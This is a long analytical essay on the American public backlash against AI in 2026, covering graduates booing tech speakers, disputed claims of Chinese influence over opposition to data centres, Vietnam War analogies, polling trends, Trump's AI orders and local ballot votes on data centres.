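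Two of the *All-In* hosts pointed to AI's economic effects rather than the industry's messaging. David Friedberg, an investor and entrepreneur, said that the gains from AI were going to a small number of people. Persily made a similar point to The Atlantic about Americans who doubt they will be the winners. Calacanis, who also made the comparison with Vietnam, said the layoffs were real. Both hosts invest in technology companies and would presumably prefer the problem to be bad wording, so their view deserves more weight than Palihapitiya's.

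### The claim that China is behind it

Baker's explanation was that "there might be a CCP-funded campaign", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, quotes him and found the idea spreading quickly among wealthy technology investors. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of the opposition to data centres was "foreign-sourced dark money", and Republicans in Congress asked the FBI and the Justice Department to look into it.

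On the same podcast in November 2025, *All-In* host David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already blamed AI's unpopularity on Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI's risks. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that the foundation's money had paid for a global campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. The foundation replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing those risks. The students whom reporters interviewed in May didn't mention godlike AI.

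The best evidence of Chinese involvement is in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which describes the company's ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans and produced posts against American data centres, many about electricity costs. OpenAI thinks a private Chinese firm working for provincial governments ran the accounts. But the posts got little attention, and Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, said of the argument over data centres that "the debate existed already." OpenAI needs data centres and would gain from showing that foreigners had stirred up the opposition, so its finding that they hadn't is fairly convincing.

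Independent researchers mostly agree. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR, "We haven't found much." In WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, social media analysts at Graphika, who had followed the subject for a year, said that Americans were leading the online opposition. They had found some Facebook pages that attacked data centres with AI-made images, but these often had administrators in Bangladesh who may only have wanted advertising money. Industry groups have collected more examples of foreign posts, but they admit in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) that they can't say precisely how many posts come from China or its proxies.

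The evidence that China pays American activists is even weaker than the evidence about social media posts. A May report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, alleged that nonprofit funding connected opponents of data centres to the Communist Party, but NPR found little direct evidence in it. O'Leary said he had found two Chinese "cells" in Utah, one of them the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah, which he accused of taking millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had been for a decade. Both organizations denied the charge, and O'Leary didn't respond to NPR's questions.

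The Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, found that foreign money had gone to groups behind a letter about data centres. Over a third of it came from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss rather than the Chinese state, and his foundation said its grants had nothing to do with the letter. In September, Owen (2026) still argued in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, that people with links to the Communist Party had "aggressively amplified" American opponents of data centres.

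Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in a few months while opinion of AI barely moved. This fits the theory, since a successful campaign against data centres would have that effect, but so would more people learning that a company wanted to build one near them. The posts that researchers have traced reached very few people, and none of this evidence is about graduates. The Arizona groups that campaigned against Schmidt did so openly, and over something other than data centres.

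## Calacanis and Marcus on AI as another Vietnam

Jason Calacanis thought the layoffs were real, and he explained the hostility to AI without invoking a Chinese campaign. He compared the graduates to the students who protested against the Vietnam War, with graduates resisting AI as an earlier generation had resisted being conscripted to fight. Gary Marcus soon took up the comparison, but he likened the AI industry to the war itself, as a hugely expensive project that carries on despite evidence that it is failing.

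### Two different comparisons

Calacanis drew the parallel on X and also discussed the speeches on 18 May in an episode of his other podcast, This Week in Startups' *Gen Z rage against the (AI) machine* (2026). One chapter of the episode is about AI's "Vietnam moment". Recall's *Gen Z rage against the (AI) machine* (2026), an automatic summary of the episode, describes young people resisting being "drafted" into an AI-driven workforce that might exploit them or cost them their jobs. It also describes a possible counterculture like the hippies of the 1960s, in which people opt out of technology and turn to socialism. (The summary is a machine's paraphrase, so Calacanis may have put all this differently.)

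Calacanis explained the economics more fully in June, in The Bulwark's *The Real Reason Silicon Valley Won't Criticize Trump* (2026), an interview with Tim Miller. He said that new graduates often take a year or two to become productive, and that a company that could train an AI instead has little reason to wait for them. He cited Shopify, which makes online shopping software and asks managers to show that they have tried doing a job with AI before they hire anyone. He called this logical for the company but "devastating for those first two or three rungs of the ladder", and said the graduates had "a reason to boo".

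He also said that these graduates had run up debts of $150,000 to $250,000. Most people who borrow for a bachelor's degree owe closer to $30,000, so he was describing a small group. But he does know what employers want. For ten years, he told Miller, founders have pitched him products explicitly meant to let a restaurant get rid of its cashiers or the person making the French fries. His forecasts call for some caution, though, because an investor in such products gains if people believe they work.

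Marcus, in *Could generative AI turn out to be the tech industry's Vietnam?*, suggests that the analogy "might run deeper" than Calacanis thought. He describes the war as an arrogant campaign that "drained resources and achieved nothing" and went on for years after the evidence had turned against it, and he asks whether AI could be a similar mistake. He writes that the industry is spending trillions of dollars, yet its products still suffer from hallucinations (confident false statements), unreliability and misalignment (pursuing something other than what people wanted), and most companies' trials of AI have shown no return on investment. He says that every time he looks at the numbers, he thinks the answer to his question is yes.

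Neither man spelled out every part of his comparison, but they imply roughly this:

| | The Vietnam War | Calacanis's comparison | Marcus's comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, soldiers and the Vietnamese | Young people who can't find work | Investors, and perhaps everyone if there is a crash |
| Who has no choice? | Men of draft age | Graduates who must adapt to AI or lose out | Nobody in particular |
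| What counts as failure? | Losing, at enormous cost | AI succeeds and the young have no place | AI never earns back what it cost |
| Who can stop it? | The president and Congress | Employers, or young people who opt out | Investors, or a government under public pressure |

### Graduates and the draft

The government drafted about 1.9 million men during the Vietnam War. Full-time students could defer their service, but the deferment ended when they left college, and in 1968 the government stopped granting it to most graduate students. A man who finished his degree that June might be called up the same summer. Calacanis's comparison fits this timing rather well. If AI's main effect so far has been on jobs that employers never fill, it also threatens people most when they leave college. Hollingsworth and Gecker reported unusually high unemployment among recent graduates, though nobody has established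 how much of it AI caused.

The fears were nearly opposite, however. Young men in the Vietnam era were afraid of being drafted, while graduates in 2026 want to work and are afraid that nobody will hire them. Sami Wargo at Marquette, for example, hadn't found an employer who would take her.

The penalties were different too. Refusing to serve was a crime that carried up to five years in prison. A graduate who refuses to use AI may end up with a worse job or no job, but she won't go to prison for it. "Drafted" is a fair word for an employee whose boss orders her to use a chatbot, but a strange one for someone the boss has decided not to hire.

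Still, the draft is useful for thinking about how a personal threat changes people's politics, because for a time the government assigned the risk at random. In December 1969 officials drew birthdays from a jar to number them in the order men would be called up. *Caught in the Draft* (2011), by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, used interviews with college-bound men from the high school class of 1965, conducted before the lottery and again in 1973. Men with low numbers, who were more likely to be drafted, had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to have abandoned the party they had supported as teenagers. Traces of these differences remained in the 1990s.

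This partly supports Calacanis. Many of the men with low draft numbers never went to Vietnam, so a threat to someone's own future can change their politics for decades even if it never materializes. It also suggests a way to test his comparison. If AI is like the draft, graduates entering jobs that AI can do should turn against it more than classmates entering safer ones. The result would be less convincing because students choose their majors, while draft numbers were assigned at random, but it would be better evidence than counting boos.

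Personal risk does not fully explain the Vietnam protests. A reader pointed out under Marcus's post that many women, who were exempt from the draft, opposed the war. Another reader, who had marched, wrote that "we recognized immoral when we saw it". Some of the 2026 graduates, such as Max Pascual in Orlando, also objected to AI for reasons beyond their own prospects.

### What Americans thought of the war

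Both comparisons rely on a familiar story in which the public, led by the young, gradually realized that the war was a mistake. The polls support the part about the public. According to Hall's *Gallup Polls #3*, Gallup repeatedly asked whether, "in view of the developments since we entered the fighting in Vietnam", the United States had made a mistake in sending troops. When Gallup first asked, in August and September 1965, 24 percent said yes and 61 percent said no. The share saying yes was 25 percent the following March and 36 percent in May.

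It took three years for a majority of Americans to turn against the Vietnam War. *Judged Vietnam Had Been a Mistake When U.S. Troop Withdrawals Began* (Heimlich, 2007) dates the first poll in which more than half called the war a mistake to August 1968. The Tet Offensive, a surprise attack across South Vietnam, had made official claims of progress hard to believe some months earlier. The share calling the war a mistake reached 61 percent in May 1971, according to Roll Call's *Record High Number of Americans Call Iraq War a Mistake* (2008), and was about the same when the United States pulled out most of its remaining troops in 1973.

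Generative AI had no such early period of public support. Americans were already unusually nervous about AI in 2024, and by early 2026 far more voters felt negative about it than positive. But public opinion can sour at different speeds. Gallup found that Americans turned against the Iraq war faster than the Vietnam war. Half called the Iraq war a mistake by the summer of 2005, and American troops stayed in Iraq for years after that.

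The Vietnam figures are discouraging for anyone who expects public opinion to stop AI soon. American soldiers kept fighting for more than four years after most Americans had decided that sending them was a mistake. Marcus thinks Calacanis "may be underrating the student's chances", but if the war is a guide, students could be on the majority side for years without winning.

The part of the story about young people is mostly wrong. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), the political scientist John Mueller found from wartime polls that people under 30 were generally more likely to support the war than their elders were. The protests were very large, but the protesters weren't typical of people their age, many of whom were working or in the military. In the 1972 presidential election, the first in which 18-year-olds could vote, about half of voters under 30 chose Richard Nixon over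 George McGovern, who had promised to end the war at once.

Later polls can easily mislead about student opposition to the Vietnam War in the 1960s, because many of the older people who now call the war a mistake must have supported it when they were young. In YouGov's *What Americans think about its military history*, 61 percent of people over 65 called it a mistake to send troops to Vietnam, compared with 48 percent of all adults. CBS News found that 57 percent of people aged 50 and over thought the country should have stayed out, against 47 percent of younger people. In the CBS poll, almost exactly the same share of each age group, about a fifth, thought the war had been right, and more of the younger group were unsure.

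AI divides the generations more clearly than the war did, at least on some questions. In Pew's February 2026 survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to expect AI to be bad for society, by a clear margin. So the angry young people Calacanis had in mind are easier to find in surveys from 2026 than in those from 1966. They also have more sympathy from other Americans. After National Guardsmen shot dead four students at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, 58 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll for *Newsweek* blamed the students. Nobody has polled Americans on who was to blame in Tucson, but AI, the target of the students' boos, is unpopular.

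### Can both comparisons be right?

Calacanis and Marcus probably can't both be right about where AI is heading. If employers can use AI in place of a junior analyst or a film editor, then it works, at least for them. If it is as unreliable as Marcus believes, companies will eventually notice and go back to hiring people. Graduates should fear the industry's success if Calacanis is right, but if Marcus is right they could wait for it to fail, although they might have to wait through a recession.

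Marcus's own essay doesn't fully take one side. He was pleased that President Trump seemed to be moving towards checks on new AI models before release, as he had predicted, and he thought "fears over Mythos" might be the reason. Mythos is the Anthropic model that the company restricted in April because it was so good at hacking. If its abilities did alarm the White House, that is evidence against the view that the industry has achieved nothing. Marcus's position is still consistent, because a technology can be both dangerous and unprofitable, and he has long worried about both, but the comparison with Vietnam doesn't describe that combination well.

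AI could take jobs and still be a bad investment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they are just good enough to replace workers but hardly any better or cheaper. Self-checkout tills are a common example. The shop needs fewer cashiers because customers do the scanning, but nobody gets much richer. If AI had the same effect in offices, graduates would lose entry-level jobs and investors would lose much of their money.

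Employers who believe the industry's AI forecasts may also stop hiring juniors this year, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. In that case, they will notice the mistake only when the work piles up, and the class of 2026 will have spent that time looking for jobs.

A reader of Marcus's post who uses AI for programming took a middle position. The reader thought AI can't replace an expert but can do the work of the two to five people a senior developer usually relies on, as long as the senior checks the results. That matches what Hosseini and Lichtinger found at firms adopting AI, where only junior employment declined. The reader worried about where companies would find senior people in ten years if they had trained none. In that case, AI could look like a success for most of a decade before anyone noticed the damage.

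### Is AI still unreliable?

Some of what AI has done since Marcus wrote in May 2026 is very hard to reconcile with a project that achieves nothing. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that settled half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis djbinder posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025.

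One of Marcus's readers had already questioned this kind of evidence, arguing that Vietnam was above all a failure of measurement. American commanders counted enemy dead and captured territory, and the numbers improved while the war was going badly. The reader thought AI companies were doing the same with benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. This is better than most arguments for the analogy, and it is probably right about some benchmarks, since a company can train a model to do well on a particular test. But it doesn't apply to the proofs, which are harder to fake than a body count because a proof checker rejects any argument with a gap in it.

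An accurate measurement can still measure the wrong thing. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they objected that mathematicians want understanding, and that a solution is only a stand-in for it. Most employers want correct invoices or meeting summaries without invented decisions, not mathematical solutions or understanding.

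Marcus has a stronger case on that sort of work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Because the rate excludes questions answered correctly, a model that can answer nearly everything could have a high rate and seldom be wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4 percent, which makes it hard to argue that all language models must guess. But a company could still buy one of the most capable models in the world and get one that guesses on about half the questions it can't answer correctly.

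A related weakness is inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers led by Kelly tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Checking such a model's work would be dull because it would nearly always be right, but a person would still have to do it.

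These results are more consistent than you would expect from the argument between AI's admirers and critics. AI is well suited to mathematical proofs because software can check them. A model can fail many times in private, and the public sees only the attempt that passed. Software can't check an office memo this way, so a person has to read it. AI in late 2026 is therefore far more capable than Marcus allowed, but the unreliability he complained about remains, and it matters most where work is hard to check.

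### Has the money come back?

The best-known evidence for Marcus's point about trials is probably *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues, a report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. That figure was repeated much more widely than the method behind it, which combined a review of public announcements with 52 interviews and a survey of 153 business leaders. The report counted a trial as a success only if it had a marked and measurable effect. A company whose staff saved an hour a day with ChatGPT would have counted as a failure if nobody had recorded the time saved.

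McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* is a sounder basis for the same complaint. In the consulting firm's survey, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and the share was flat. AI improved enormously over the period, so more companies should have seen an effect if better models were all they needed. This is the hardest fact in the debate for the industry to explain, although the survey came out in August, before the autumn's most striking results.

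The usual explanation is that the gains take time. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories gained little from electricity for decades, because owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. Output rose quickly only once they had redesigned the buildings. AI may well follow the same course. But American generals in Vietnam also asked for more time, and the 37 percent figure is consistent both with a technology that needs longer to deliver gains and with one that will never deliver them.

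By some measures, those who sell AI have fared much better than those who buy it. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market flotation on record, selling about $81 billion of shares. Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. The share price fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45 percent above it. Share prices reflect forecasts of profit, though, and Marcus claims those forecasts are wrong, so a high price can't refute him until the profits arrive.

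Revenue is better evidence because customers are spending their own money, but most of it goes to very few companies. According to Recall, the *This Week in Startups* hosts went through estimates for about 30 AI start-ups, in which OpenAI and Anthropic took 89 percent of the revenue, up 4.5 points in six months. The hosts also said that companies were selling access to AI models at a massive loss, as Uber and Lyft once did with taxi rides. If so, some of the revenue shows only that people will buy AI for less than it costs to provide. Uber did eventually turn a profit by raising prices and cutting costs. In December, *Fortune* carried a report that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating.

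Marcus put the cost of the Vietnam War at "about a trillion in today's dollars", which is about right. In *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010), Stephen Daggett of the Congressional Research Service estimated its military cost at $738 billion in 2011 dollars, or a little over $1 trillion now. That figure excludes veterans' care and doesn't account for the deaths of roughly 58,000 Americans and well over a million Vietnamese.

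Marcus's comparison of scale is much less of an exaggeration than it sounds. Five technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to Bloomberg, so on paper the AI build-out will cost about three times as much as the Vietnam War. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, so it is fairer to compare single years. The war cost 2.3 percent of US GDP at its peak in 1968, Daggett found. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, which is also a little over 2 percent of GDP, though not all of it is for AI or in the United States.

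### Private money and public risk

One reader objected in a reply to Marcus that taxpayers paid for the war, while corporations are paying for the data centres, and that the two "should not be confused". This is a strong objection. Taxpayers in 1967 were not given a choice about funding the war, whereas anyone who thinks AI is a folly can decline to buy the shares. A company that wastes its own money has also done nothing comparable to conscripting people and killing others.

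Private projects also fail differently, often leaving something useful behind. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but the cable later carried online video. The same reader argued that data centres would remain useful as AI programs improved. This is only partly convincing, because computer chips age much faster than cable. On *This Week in Startups*, the hosts doubted that today's equipment would have much use after four to six years, although they noted that Anthropic had just agreed to use a data centre whose chips were about two years old. The telecoms bubble is a better comparison than Vietnam for the enterprise Marcus describes.

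The reply to the objection is that the public ends up sharing private losses on this scale. One of Marcus's readers demanded no more taxpayer bailouts, and another asked how much of the burden of a crash the booing students would have to bear. They had some reason to worry, because in November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop" could help the company borrow more cheaply. She withdrew the remark within hours, and the White House's David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI, but governments haven't always meant such assurances.

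Taxpayers are already contributing on a smaller scale. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies to business, found in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year to tax breaks for data centres. Ordinary savers are also exposed, because large technology companies make up so much of the American stock market that almost anyone with a pension fund owns shares in them. The Anthropic flotation increased the number of people exposed. Before November, venture capitalists and other large investors would have borne most of the loss if the company had failed.

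AI is privately funded, but the public bears much of the risk, which makes it more like a bank than a war. The graduates would be badly placed in a crash because people who leave college in a recession earn less for years. They would also have missed out on jobs twice, first because of what AI was expected to do and then because it failed to do it.

Private ownership also affects who can stop the spending. Congress could end the war by refusing to pay for it, and in 1973 it finally did. No single vote would stop the AI build-out, and each company has a reason to continue as long as its rivals do. Investors can take their money out as soon as they lose faith, which taxpayers in the 1960s couldn't do. Investors have also been warned more openly. The Pentagon Papers, a secret government history that leaked in 1971, revealed that officials had doubted the war in private while reporting progress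 in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI, by contrast, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and they went on investing. But selling is a limited way to stop a company's spending. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who think his spending is a mistake can sell their shares but can't overrule him.

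## Whether May 2026 was a turning point

People could mistake the boos of May 2026 for the moment when Americans turned against AI, because the boos were loud and easy to film, but Americans were already wary of AI by then. People often describe the Tet Offensive as the moment when Americans turned against the Vietnam War, though opinion had already been souring for about two years.

A turning point is a moment after which opinion or behaviour moves in a new direction, or clearly faster in the old one. To find one, you need measurements from before and after it, preferably several from before, because if hostility was already growing, it would be higher in July than in March even if nobody had booed.

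The boos could also have been a symptom of a trend already under way. In that case, opinion would have been souring before May and would have continued to sour at about the same rate. If the boos were a trigger, they set off a change that was ready to happen but might otherwise have come later. If they were a moment of publicity, they changed only how many people had noticed the hostility to AI. Journalists would have written far more about it after Schmidt's speech, while people's answers to pollsters stayed the same.

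### What the commentators said about timing

Goldberg treated the boos as a symptom of wider hostility to AI. She wrote that Caulfield shouldn't have been surprised, because evidence of a "ferocious backlash" was "everywhere". She cited calls for moratoriums on data centres from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left and James Fishback, a candidate for governor of Florida, on the right. She also pointed to the latest season of the HBO comedy *Hacks*, in which hatred of AI was central, and to a Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home. Goldberg had been writing about the subject for months. In *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?*, Goldberg (2025) agreed with the right-wing commentator Matt Walsh that the country was "sleepwalking into a dystopia".

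Marcus wrote that the backlash was "growing fast", but he also said he had been talking about it for some time. Alissa Quart's *College Grads Are Rejecting AI En Masse* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes a sea change in how graduates receive people from Silicon Valley. Technology executives used to be popular commencement speakers, she writes, because they came from a growing industry that hired many young graduates. Her example is Steve Jobs, whose 2005 Stanford speech people still quote. The comparison is good, but it covers 21 years, with the techlash in the middle. Quart calls the contempt at the ceremonies a "glaring sign", so she too seems to regard it as a symptom.

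Only Big Technology dated the change to May. It argued that "given what's happened on American campuses over the past week", AI now faced a public relations emergency. The hosts of *All-In* had been discussing much the same emergency since the winter. According to the summary in Spoken Goods' *Tucker Carlson* (2025), Carlson complained in a December 2025 episode that the industry had never explained what ordinary people would gain from AI, so they thought mainly about the risks. Shortform's *Iran War, Oil Shock, Off Ramps, AI's Revenue Explosion and PR Nightmare* (2026) reports that in a March episode with "PR Nightmare" in its title, David Sacks blamed alarming statements by executives such as Dario Amodei. Both summaries are by outsiders and may not reproduce the speakers' words. In April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described young adults as frightened and even angry about AI.

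The timing of news coverage made the backlash in May look more sudden than it was. Gallup had asked about data centres in early March, but the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) came out on 14 May, the day before Schmidt spoke. The New York Times released its poll four days later. People following the news that week would have seen what looked like several new signs of opposition, but at least one of them, the Gallup poll, was two months old.

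PR Daily's *Students booing AI at commencement signals a larger shift in perception*, written for public relations professionals, warned that boos "are not a public opinion poll" and cited a 2025 survey in which 85 percent of college students used AI. The warning is fair, although students who use AI can still dislike it. The article also called the boos part of a "broader societal reckoning" with AI. This may be true, but the boos can't show it because, as the article itself said, they are not a poll.

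### How booing could spread

Even if the booing started as a symptom, it might have changed things. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people often hide their opinions when they expect trouble for expressing them. Each of them sees nobody objecting and underestimates how many others agree. One of his examples was East Germany in 1989. As the crowds in Leipzig grew and the police held back, people who had kept quiet found out how common their opinion was, and more of them joined in. The government lost power within weeks. People had learned what their neighbours thought, and few had needed to change their own minds about the government.

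The sociologist Mark Granovetter had worked out the arithmetic of such crowds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He supposed that each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be doing something before that person will join. Imagine two rows of ten graduates who all dislike AI equally but differ in how willing they are to boo:

| | Thresholds of the ten graduates | How many boo |
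| --- | --- | --- |
| Row A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Row B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In row A, the graduate with a threshold of 0 starts booing without any encouragement. The one with a threshold of 1 hears her and joins in, which makes two, enough for the next graduate, and so on until all ten are booing. Row B is the same except that the second graduate needs two people to go first instead of one, so nobody joins the first graduate and she stops. A reporter would describe row A as furious and row B as polite, though the two rows hold the same opinions.

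Now suppose row B had watched the video from Orlando the week before. The second graduate decides that booing is less embarrassing than he thought, and his threshold drops from 2 to 1. Row B now has the same thresholds as row A, so all ten boo. The video triggered the booing, but nobody in the row thinks worse of AI than before.

Kuran's half of this theory fits AI rather badly. Americans had been telling pollsters for years that AI worried them, and comedians and senators were saying so in public. Some students may have kept quiet about their worries in front of recruiters, since many job ads asked for people who would "collaborate with AI". But Maitraye Das found that students hid from each other how much they used it.

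Granovetter's half is more plausible, at least inside a stadium, where it is much easier to boo as one of thousands. It is harder to show that booing spread from one university to the next. Graduates in Tennessee booed Borchetta before the Florida video went viral. Graduates in Tucson had a week to see it, but student groups there had asked people to boo Schmidt for other reasons.

The model also limits what opinion polls can show. Polls should detect a change if the boos changed people's minds, but they might miss one if the boos changed only what people were willing to do in public, because behaviour could then change while opinion stayed flat.

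### Adult opinion before and after May

A pollster who repeats a question will almost never get exactly the same result twice, because each sample contains different people. If half of all Americans are worried about AI and a pollster asks 1,000 of them, the standard error, which measures how far a sample typically is from the true figure, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is the square root of 2 times as large, or about 2.2 points, because both samples can be off. In 95 percent of comparisons, the gap produced by chance alone will be no more than about twice that, or 4.4 points.

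A change of less than about four points between two polls of 1,000 people may be due to chance. The threshold is often higher because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which usually adds error. Annenberg's weighting, for example, would raise it from 4.4 points to about 5.7.

Pew has the longest series, from its question about whether AI makes people more excited or more concerned. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the dates and results for all adults:

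| When Pew asked | More concerned than excited | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | +1 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | +14 |
| August 2024 | 51% | −1 |
| June 2025 | 50% | −1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | +2 |

The latest survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a rise of 2 points in a year could easily be chance. If this series has a turning point, it came in the first half of 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when this year's graduates were freshmen.

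Adults under 30 are the exception. As McClain and Park found, their concern kept climbing, but it rose by 8 points in the year to June 2025 and by 8 points again in the year to June 2026. That is the steady rise one would expect if the boos were a symptom. (An annual survey can't show in which month of the year the rise happened.)

Gallup's figures show that Americans stopped warming to AI, but the boos can explain almost none of this change, which came too early. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs also rose, from 73 to 79 percent. Gallup (2026) interviewed its 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May, but Caulfield did not speak until the evening of 8 May, and Schmidt spoke on 15 May.

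Quinnipiac University (2026) found even steeper rises than Gallup's, and these came earlier still, before the May 2026 boos. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. The share who thought that the people leading AI's development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 percent, which supports Goldberg's argument about power.

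Several pollsters have asked whether AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent thought so in February. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent on 9–11 May, before Schmidt spoke, and 65 percent on a similar question between 29 May and 1 June, after two weeks of coverage. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64 percent in an AP-NORC poll in late September. These polls show no sign of a rise after May, but they don't prove that opinion stood still, because the questions weren't identical and AP-NORC gives no earlier figure of its own.

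Opinion about AI's effect on the economy was similarly flat. In February, 45 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that the effect would be mostly negative, a figure that hadn't changed significantly since September 2025. Around the start of June it was 41 percent, though the question's wording may have differed slightly.

The best single test is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people before and after the boos, which removes most of the chance differences between two separate samples. The report compares the answers that 1,241 people gave in February and March with those they gave in June and July. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. So if the boos turned Americans against AI, they probably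 raised that share by no more than about two points, unless something else was lowering it at the same time.

The boos don't seem to have brought AI to many more people's attention either. Of Annenberg's respondents, 27 percent had heard, read or seen "a great deal" about AI in the spring and 23 percent in the summer. The boos were very big news among people who already followed AI.

Adult opinion of AI had worsened over the previous year and did not shift sharply in or after May. Even a clear shift would have been hard to attribute to the graduates, because in the same month Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical about AI and employers blamed AI for more layoffs than any other cause.

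### Trump and the industry

In January 2026 Marcus predicted in *Politico* that by the end of the year President Trump would have "begun to distance himself" from the strongly pro-industry AI policies of 2025. In May Marcus thought this was happening sooner than he had expected, because Trump was considering a government check on new models before their release. Marcus compared this check to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, an approach he had recommended for AI three years earlier.

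Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, six days after Schmidt's speech, but called it off that day. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), he worried that it could shrink America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg played a key part in lobbying him. Any pressure from the boos should have been strongest that week, yet he did what the industry's lobbyists wanted.

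He signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. It set up a process for companies to share their most advanced models voluntarily, so that the government could strengthen its defences against hacking. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", the White House wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). AI companies could ignore the process, unlike drug companies, which need FDA approval before they can sell a medicine. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, called the order a step in the right direction.

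The graduates almost certainly did not cause the order. Semafor traced it to fears that systems like Anthropic's Mythos could threaten national security and the economy, and Marcus himself suspected the same. Officials had also briefed the AI companies on the order before Trump called off the signing, so most of the work on it was probably done before the speech in Tucson.

Trump went further on September 29, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). Its commitments are voluntary, but Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This is more than Trump asked of them in 2025.

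However, the accord may not have distanced Trump from the industry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by September the leaders of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted, again because of China. TechRadar (2026) reports that he also accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty.

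Marcus's forecast was therefore about half right. Trump has begun to ask for some safeguards, which is all the forecast required. But he still wants AI companies to build as fast as they can, and his changes of course followed security worries and industry requests more closely than the public mood. He had reason to pay attention to the public, since 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the September poll. The Democrats were hardly in a better position. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted them more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

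### Data centres and the midterms

Big Technology forecast that the 2028 presidential campaign "could feature talk of" data-centre bans and a government AI "kill switch". Talk of bans came about six months later, in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that ten states had 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and that voters went against the data centres in 40 of them.

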